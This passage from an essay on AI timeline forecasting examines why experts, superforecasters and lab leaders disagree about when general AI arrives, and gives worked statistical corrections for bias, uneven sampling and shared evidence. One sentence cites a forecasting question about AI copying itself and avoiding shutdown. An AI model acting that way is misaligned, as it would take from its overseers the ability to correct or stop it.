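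Metaculus users have recently moved away from the lab leaders' dates. 80,000 Hours reports that their dates for a 25% and a 50% chance of general AI both moved two years later in the year to February 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo also moved their forecasts later during 2025. These forecasters follow the news closely and already expected AGI nearly as soon as the lab leaders did, so their shift is some evidence that the lab leaders' dates are too early. But the shift is small compared with how much Metaculus users had shortened their forecasts since 2020.

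The groups are moving towards each other, with the cautious ones moving much further. They could still agree on a wrong date if they all share the same mistake.

### Why don't they persuade each other?

In principle, experts and sceptics could come to agree before events settle the question. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start with the same beliefs and reason perfectly from their evidence must assign an event the same probability if their probabilities are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that both people know each other's probability, both know that the other knows it, and so on.

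The theorem works because people can infer something about each other's evidence from their forecasts. Suppose an insider and an outsider both start out thinking there is a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and each runs a private test. The insider's test is right 90% of the time and the result is yes, so the insider's forecast rises to 90%. The outsider's test is right 60% of the time and the result is no, so the outsider's forecast falls to 40%.

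When they hear each other's forecasts, each can infer the other's test result. Starting from even odds, the insider's result multiplies the odds by 9 (0.9 / 0.1) and the outsider's multiplies them by two thirds (0.4 / 0.6). If the tests' errors are independent, the combined odds are 6 to 1, so both people should now forecast about 86%. The outsider moves by 46 percentage points and the insider by only 4, because the insider had better evidence. Neither has to reveal details of their test, so a lab with secret results could persuade people just by announcing its forecast.

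This works only if the outsider trusts the insider's number. If the outsider thinks the insider would say 90% whatever the test showed, perhaps to attract investors, the outsider learns nothing from the announcement and should stay at 40%. People may also start with different beliefs about how quickly the world changes. A lasting disagreement therefore shows that at least one of Aumann's conditions fails, but it doesn't show which side is wrong.

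XPT shows how hard it is to agree about dates in practice. Participants spent four months discussing their forecasts in teams, with rewards for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. At the end, according to Hadshar, superforecasters put advanced AI in 2060 and experts in 2046. To count as advanced AI, a single system had to pass four tests, including a two-hour Turing test and a difficult video game. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any of the tournament's other subjects.

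Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues then studied a smaller group more closely in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The worried participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and people in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Both groups read background material, debated in writing and on video calls, and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

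The two groups disagreed about risk rather than dates. The worried participants' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate did not cause all of this small change. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

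The sceptics and the worried participants could each summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. They also mostly agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive this century. The sceptics gave a 90% chance of AI that exceeds people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, and the worried participants gave 88%. They disagreed far more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median of 2045 among the worried participants and 2450 among the sceptics.

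Different expectations for the next few years explained little of the gap. One of the best questions the participants found for narrowing it was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. Rosenberg and colleagues found deeper differences in outlook. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument, which the worried participants gave more weight.

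The result suggests that people disagree mainly about how to interpret evidence. If they had disagreed because one side knew facts that the other didn't, eight weeks should have been long enough to share most of them, apart from company secrets. Disagreement about when human-level AI will arrive could have the same cause, but nobody has run a similar study on it.

### From short-range forecasts to distant dates

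The evidence so far suggests that AI specialists have some relevant knowledge and that lab leaders overstate how soon AI will matter. Specialists were less surprised than superforecasters by progress after 2022, and cautious groups later moved towards earlier dates. The failed prediction about code suggests that the most optimistic dates are too early, as does the fact that progress has been slower than *AI 2027* predicted. But all of these results cover only a few years, and people who forecast the next few years well may not be accurate about the 2040s.

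XPT participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was nearly uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risks. Superforecasters' long-range answers were also unstable. Hadshar reports that they gave AGI a 20.5% chance by 2050 in the tournament, but only a 13% chance by 2070 in a later survey that defined AGI differently.

One reason is that forecasters can agree about how AI will score on tests but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a coauthor of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who cofounded the AI company Mechanize and expects AGI to take decades. Much of their disagreement is about whether high test scores bring AI close to doing real jobs. If both predict next year's scores correctly, that won't show which of them is right about AGI.

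Forecasters could also agree about real abilities for years and then diverge. For example, the two invented forecasters who think human-level AI needs ten doublings from 2 hours might both expect a doubling every six months from the end of 2026 until the end of 2029, which would leave four doublings. One expects the same pace to continue and predicts human-level AI at the end of 2031. The other expects the next doubling to take one year, then two, four and eight, and predicts the end of 2044. Their forecasts of abilities would earn identical scores for the first three years, even though their dates for human-level AI are 13 years apart.

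More of XPT's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1, because both groups expected that he wouldn't. An early arrival of AGI would therefore be much stronger evidence about which group understood AI better than several more years without it.

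## How should a forecast be corrected for bias, or for knowledge?

The right correction depends on why a group's date differs from everyone else's. If AGI researchers predict human-level AI early only because optimists choose their field, the correction should add about 17 years to their date. No correction is needed if they predict it early because they know more.

*Partial Information Framework* (2015), a statistics paper on combining estimates, splits a forecaster's error into bias, which is consistently in one direction, and noise, which has no consistent direction. It suggests removing the bias first and then combining the corrected forecasts. Both steps assume that the forecasts use the same definition of human-level AI.

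### Selection into a field

Suppose a field contains a share s of a population, and the whole gap between its mean date and everyone else's exists because optimists prefer to join it. The population's mean date is s × (field's date) + (1 − s) × (everyone else's date). If that mean is correct, then:

field's date is too early by (1 − s) × gap

everyone else's date is too late by s × gap

If AGI researchers make up 5% of all AI researchers and the gap is 18 years, the AGI researchers are 17.1 years too early and the others are 0.9 years too late. Correcting the 2015 dates of 2033 and 2051 by these amounts gives 2050 for both groups. The 5% is an assumption, but the exact share makes little difference while it is small. The correction for AGI researchers is 17.8 years if their share is 1%, and 14.4 years if it is 20%.

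The share of the gap that selection explains matters much more. If selection explains only half, the AGI researchers' correction falls to 8.6 years. Anyone who uses this formula has to guess the share, because the shape of the two groups' curves doesn't determine it.

The formula also assumes that people outside the field know as much as people inside it. AI Impacts defines the bias by comparing experts with random people who became well informed, but most outsiders are not well informed. The assumption is fairly reasonable when comparing AGI researchers with other AI researchers, since they share much of their training, but much less so when comparing AI researchers with the public.

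The formula is exact only for means, and 2033 and 2051 are medians, but this is a smaller problem. In the earlier invented example where a field attracts the most optimistic tenth of a population, the medians are 27 years apart. The field's forecast is 25 years too early, and the formula gives 24.3.

### Uneven sampling

Selection would not bias a pooled date if each group supplied predictions in proportion to its size, AI Impacts points out, because the optimists inside a field would balance the more cautious people outside it. But AGI researchers supplied 13 of the 29 predictions that the two research groups have made since 2000, which is surely far more than their share of the field. To correct for this, give each group its real share instead of its share of the sample:

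pooled date = sum of (real share × group's date)

The table applies this to the group medians from 2015. All the "real" shares are assumptions.

| Groups | Weights | Pooled date |
|---|---|---|
| AGI and AI researchers | As sampled: 13 and 16 predictions | 2043 |
| AGI and AI researchers | 5% and 95% | 2050 |
| All four | As sampled: 13, 16, 6 futurists and 6 "others" | 2050 |
| All four | 1% AGI, 19% AI, 1% futurists, 79% "others" | 2090 |

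Reweighting the two research groups moves the pooled date 7 years later, and reweighting all four groups moves it 40 years later. The 40-year shift depends almost entirely on the six "others", each of whom would carry 13% of the total weight. If their median is 2062 instead of 2101 (AI Impacts gives both), the pooled date falls from 2090 to 2059.

Weighting groups by their real sizes is also strange if the population includes everyone. The public would outweigh all the researchers, although few members of the public have studied the question. Reweighting makes the most sense when everyone in the population is about equally well informed.

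Averaging group medians gives only an approximation. The weighted average of Müller and Bostrom's four group medians is 2045, but the median of all their respondents was 2040. If the individual answers are available, it is better to weight each one by its group's real share ÷ sample share and then take the weighted median. For the first two rows of the table, each AGI researcher would have a weight of 0.11 and each AI researcher a weight of 1.72. Adamczewski similarly gave the two ESPAI questions equal weight by resampling the answers to the question that fewer people had answered.

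### Publication bias

People who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to say so publicly, so a survey of a group is usually a better guide than its members' public statements. If there is no survey, one can add the typical difference between the two:

corrected date = stated date + usual difference between surveys and statements

AI Impacts roughly estimates this difference at a decade or a little less. Adding the full ten years moves the AI researchers' median from 2051 to 2061, close to the 2062 that AI researchers gave Kruel in interviews. AGI researchers gave Kruel a slightly earlier date than they gave in public, so the interviews provide no reason to move their median.

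AI Impacts did not control for most other differences between surveys and statements. It criticises a similar comparison by Armstrong and Sotala, which used statements mostly from recent decades and survey answers all from 1973.

Adding a fixed number of years also works poorly for short forecasts. When AI Impacts made its comparison, the typical prediction was for about 30 years ahead, so adding a decade lengthened the wait by a third. Hassabis's forecast of 2030 is four years away, so adding a decade would make the wait three and a half times as long. Lengthening it by a third would move his date only to 2031.

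Three of the early surveys that AI Impacts reviewed took respondents from AGI conferences. Using one of these surveys in place of a statement would reduce publication bias but not selection bias.

### Planning fallacy

The planning fallacy should shorten every wait by the same proportion, so the correction multiplies the wait instead of adding years:

corrected wait = stated wait × (actual time ÷ predicted time in past forecasts)

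The difficulty is choosing the past forecasts:

| Past forecasts | Ratio | A 5-year wait becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology students' theses | 1.64 | 8.2 years |
| *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 | 1.54 | 7.7 years |
| Milestones in the 2016 ESPAI | About 1 | 5 years |
| Simple Python code in the 2022 ESPAI | 0.2 to 0.4 | 1 to 2 years |

Progress ran at about 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, so its ratio is 1 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.5. This is probably the best ratio for correcting lab leaders' forecasts, because their outlook is similar. 80,000 Hours says the leaders expect AGI in two to five years, which the ratio would stretch to about three to eight. This fits the charity's own guess that progress will be slower than the leaders expect, but maybe only by a few years.

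Published researchers have not been so consistently optimistic. The dates they predicted for AI milestones in 2016 were about right on balance, and Alexander adds that only one of the forecasts they were 90% sure of had failed, which was that AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds. In 2022, they expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027, but according to 80,000 Hours, it could do so by 2023 or 2024.

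Multiplying the researchers' current 18-year wait for HLMI by the Python ratio would give a date between 2028 and 2032, as early as the lab leaders' dates. One simple task is too little evidence for such a large change. The sample is also biased, because a ratio can be calculated only for milestones that AI has already reached. Leaving out milestones that are overdue makes forecasters look too cautious.

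### Private information

If AGI researchers predict early because they know more, moving their date later would discard what they know. The correction is to leave the date alone and give it more weight:

combined log wait = w × ln(insider's wait) + (1 − w) × ln(outsider's wait)

If an insider expects to wait 5 years for human-level AI and an outsider expects to wait 24, weighting them equally gives a combined wait of 11 years. Giving the insider 80% of the weight shortens it to 7 years.

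If the insider is unbiased and knows everything the outsider knows, the insider's forecast should get all the weight, but insiders rarely meet both conditions. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) warns that listening only to the most accurate expert can waste a lot of information that the others have. A lab researcher may know what the next model can do, while an economist knows more about which parts of a job are hardest to automate.

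Correcting a forecast for knowledge is hard because a date alone doesn't show how much the forecaster knows. Suppose two people start at 50% and both now give human-level AI an 80% chance by 2040. If each has seen a separate piece of evidence, each piece multiplied the odds by 4, so together they make the odds 16 to 1, or 94%. If both have seen the same piece, the combined forecast should still be 80%.

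*Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments* (2018) studies an outsider who sees the experts' forecasts but not their evidence. It cites a proof that with many experts and no other knowledge, there is no reliable way to combine a single set of forecasts. So it is worth asking insiders for their reasons: which trend they rely on, what they think AI still can't do, and what result would change their minds. Once an outsider has checked a reason, the insider's reputation matters much less.

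### When the mixture is unknown

Insiders may be both biased and better informed. Precision weighting accounts for both by shifting the insider's date to remove the expected bias, then giving more weight to forecasts whose remaining error is likely to be smaller.

The calculation uses the logarithm of the wait, because errors in long forecasts tend to be proportional and a wait can't be negative. If T is the true wait, then:

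ln(insider's wait) = ln(T) + bias + noise

ln(outsider's wait) = ln(T) + noise

Suppose the insider's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 (a typical error of a factor of about 1.6). The outsider knows less, so their noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 (a factor of about 2.2). The insider's expected bias is −0.4, which makes the stated wait about a third too short. That bias is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.4.

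1. **Remove the expected bias.** The insider's 5 years has a logarithm of 1.61. Adding 0.4 gives 2.01, or 7.5 years. The outsider's 24 years has a logarithm of 3.18 and stays the same.
2. **Find the remaining variances.** The insider's is 0.5² + 0.4² = 0.41, because uncertainty about the bias adds to the noise. The outsider's is 0.8² = 0.64.
3. **Choose the weight.** If the errors are independent, the combined variance is w² × 0.41 + (1 − w)² × 0.64. This is smallest when its derivative is zero, at w = 0.64 / (0.41 + 0.64) = 0.61. Each forecast's weight is then proportional to its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance.
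4. **Combine.** 0.61 × 2.01 + 0.39 × 3.18 = 2.47, which is about 12 years.

Counting from 2026, human-level AI would arrive in about 2038. The combined log wait has a standard deviation of 0.5, so there is about a two-thirds chance that the true wait is between 7 and 19 years. Someone who assumed the insider had no bias would give the insider's forecast 72% of the weight and get a wait of about 8 years, or 2034.

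The model also estimates how much of the disagreement comes from bias. The two log waits differ by 1.57, of which the expected bias accounts for 0.4. The model divides the other 1.17 in proportion to three variances: 0.16 for the uncertainty about the bias, 0.25 for the insider's noise and 0.64 for the outsider's noise. In total, bias explains 37% of the gap, the insider's noise 18% and the outsider's noise 45%. The outsider's error is therefore probably the largest part of the gap, even though only the insider is assumed to be biased.

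Other assumptions give different answers:

| Change to the assumptions | Insider's weight | Combined wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 12 years |
| The insider certainly has no bias | 72% | 8 years |
| Expected bias is 0 but still uncertain | 61% | 9 years |
| Bias is exactly −0.4 | 72% | 10 years |
| Expected bias is −0.8 | 61% | 15 years |
| The bias has a standard deviation of 0.8 | 42% | 15 years |
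| The outsider's noise is 0.5 | 38% | 15 years |
| The outsider is biased late by 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.4 | 66% | 10 years |

The combined wait stays between 8 and 15 years, a narrower range than the 5 to 24 years that the two forecasters gave. But all these inputs are judgements. In fields with repeated forecasts, the weights can come from past performance, an approach that *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) traces to Bates and Granger in 1969. Human-level AI will arrive only once, so the weights for its forecasters have to come from records on smaller questions.

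More complete models need even more inputs. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) includes a starting probability for the event, each expert's bias, calibration and accuracy, and how much the experts depend on each other. The example here has no starting estimate of its own and treats the two people's errors as independent.

A compromise can also leave out the possibility that one side is right. If the insider's and the outsider's corrected forecasts each have a 50% chance of being the right one to use, the median wait is still about 12 or 13 years, but the two-thirds range widens from 7–19 years to about 5–36. This wider range supports the advice in *Broad timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, to spread one's probability over many years when experts disagree this much. Ord notes that even Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting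 powerful AI soon, has an 80% interval for some abilities that runs from 2027 to after 2050.

### Double counting

Precision weighting gives the wrong answer if it treats shared evidence as independent. Suppose a journalist interviews the insider and repeats the forecast of 5 years. This adds no new evidence, but counting the journalist as a second insider would make the combined forecast earlier and more confident, shortening the wait from 12 years to 10 and reducing the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.39.

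When two forecasters rely partly on the same evidence, the weight has to allow for the covariance C, which measures how far their errors move together:

w = (outsider's variance − C) / (insider's variance + outsider's variance − 2C)

If the errors in the main example have a correlation of 0.5, C is 0.26. The insider's weight rises from 61% to 71%, because more of what the outsider knows is already in the insider's forecast. The combined wait falls to about 10 years, and its standard deviation rises to 0.6. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes a more general model in which the best weights depend on how much the experts' information overlaps.

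Shared errors also limit what a large survey can show. If each pair of respondents has errors with a correlation of ρ, then n people are worth only this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between their errors were 0.3, the 1,580 respondents to the 2024 ESPAI would provide about as much information as 3.3 independent forecasters, and 100 respondents would provide almost as much. The real correlation is unknown, but it is unlikely to be near zero because published researchers read the same papers and use the same AI models. So the outsider's noise in the example should not shrink towards zero just because the outsider represents thousands of people.

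Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that few people who quote a date have worked it out themselves, and that everyone's knowledge might come from the same ten or so people. In a follow-up, *Deference on AI timelines survey results*, 91 users of two online forums named the people and groups they deferred to most. The survey was open to anyone, so it does not show how common deference is among researchers.

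Clarke's remedy is for people to say whom they are relying on. A commenter on *Broad timelines* follows a similar rule, usually giving a date close to the one they would hold without deferring to anyone. Taking other experts into account would make the commenter's median somewhat later and the range a bit wider. The version without deference is more useful to someone combining forecasts, because it repeats less of what the others have said.

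### What reviewers do in practice

Published reviews use much simpler methods. 80,000 Hours compares the years by which five groups give AGI a 25% chance of arriving. Most of these forecasts were made in 2023 or early 2025, and their definitions of AGI differ.

| Group | 25% chance by | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | 2026 | See the next models first | Incentives to exaggerate |
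| Published AI researchers | About 2032 | Understand the technology | Inconsistent answers |
| Metaculus users | 2027 | Good at short-range forecasts | Unusually interested in AI |
| XPT superforecasters | 2047 | Good at short-range forecasts | Answered in 2022, before ChatGPT |
| Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters | About 2029 | Strong record and some knowledge of AI | Selected for interest in AI |

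The reviewer, Benjamin Todd, puts "some weight on all the groups" but gives no numbers. He concludes that experts consider AGI before 2030 a realistic possibility, though many expect it to take much longer. The simple average of the five dates is 2032. Without the superforecasters' old forecast, it would be 2028 or 2029, so the choice of groups matters even for a cautious conclusion like his.

In a 2023 review, Epoch AI did publish its weights. Staff members rated how far they trusted each forecast of general or transformative AI, and Epoch AI averaged their ratings:

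| Forecast based on judgement | Median date | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 2043 | 40% |
| Metaculus users | 2039 | 23% |
| Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at Open Philanthropy | 2040 | 17% |
| Holden Karnofsky, its cofounder | 2060 | 12% |
| Published AI researchers (2022 ESPAI) | 2059 | 8% |

The combined median was 2045. Samotsvety's forecast came from eight people and ESPAI's from 738, so weighting by head count would have almost reversed the weights. The weights made little difference, though, as they give a 57% chance of arrival by 2050 and equal weights would have given 53%. Overlap between the forecasts is a more serious concern, because Samotsvety chose its members partly for their results on Metaculus.

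Sarma and colleagues, who wrote their 2026 review for the research organisation RAND, advise against averaging forecasts as though they were independent. They also see no empirical basis for choosing between knowledge of AI and skill at forecasting. (The later scoring of XPT provides a little, but only from four outcomes in AI.) They prefer to ask which view of progress produces each date:

- Some people expect larger versions of current systems to be enough, which suggests the late 2020s or early 2030s.
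- Some expect AGI to need new ideas, which suggests anything from the 2030s to after 2050.
- Some doubt mainly that AI will transform the economy quickly, whatever the date of AGI.

This makes it easier to see what evidence would change a forecast. However, anyone who needs a probability must still decide how likely each view is, which is another way of choosing weights.

Sarma and colleagues also rate how consistent and independent the evidence is, but not how accurate it is. They call growth in computing power, investment and the general move towards earlier dates highly robust signals, and give specific predicted dates a low rating. The high rating for the move towards earlier dates seems generous, since they also warn that forecasters and labs share social networks and can make the same errors. Surveys, markets and models may all have moved partly because the same people influenced them.

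The review may itself be biased, because language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of its text, and it discusses forecasts by those companies' leaders. The human researchers checked the drafts and say they saw no pattern of errors that favoured one conclusion.

### Arguing from trends instead

Todd prefers to argue "bottom up", from what drives AI progress, rather than rely on the groups' forecasts. The case for this is strong, because anyone can check a trend in computing power or test results without deciding whether a lab leader is honest or a professor is out of date. Sarma and colleagues add that several trends can confirm or contradict each other, and that similar methods worked reasonably well for computer chips.

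But trends need judgement too. Take METR's result of 3.1 hours at 80% success, from May 2026, as a starting point. Over 2019–2025, the length of task that AI could complete with 50% success doubled about every seven months, and recent data suggest a faster pace. The table shows when AI would complete longer tasks with 80% success if that length doubled every seven months or every four:

| Length of task | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
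|---|---|---|
| A working week (40 hours) | July 2028 | August 2027 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | October 2031 | June 2029 |

The same starting point gives dates more than four years apart, depending on the length and pace a forecaster chooses. The forecaster must also decide whether the trend will continue and whether software tasks are a good guide to other work. Sarma and colleagues warn that extrapolation can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau, and that developers may train their systems to do well on a measure without improving the underlying ability.

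More elaborate models do not remove the problem. Cotra's 2020 model, which compared the computing power available for AI with estimates of what the brain uses, gave a median of about 2050. Analysts who put newer trends into models of this kind get dates around 2030. In Epoch AI's review, the medians of the five formal models ranged from 2052 to after 3000, while the forecasts based on judgement ranged only from 2039 to 2060. The forecasters who relied on judgement may have agreed more because they had read the same models and each other's forecasts, so their agreement does not prove that they were accurate.

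A trend forecast can go into the precision-weighting formula as a third estimate, with its own bias and noise. Insiders and outsiders have usually seen the trend already, so the trend forecast should get less weight than an equally precise forecast based on new evidence.
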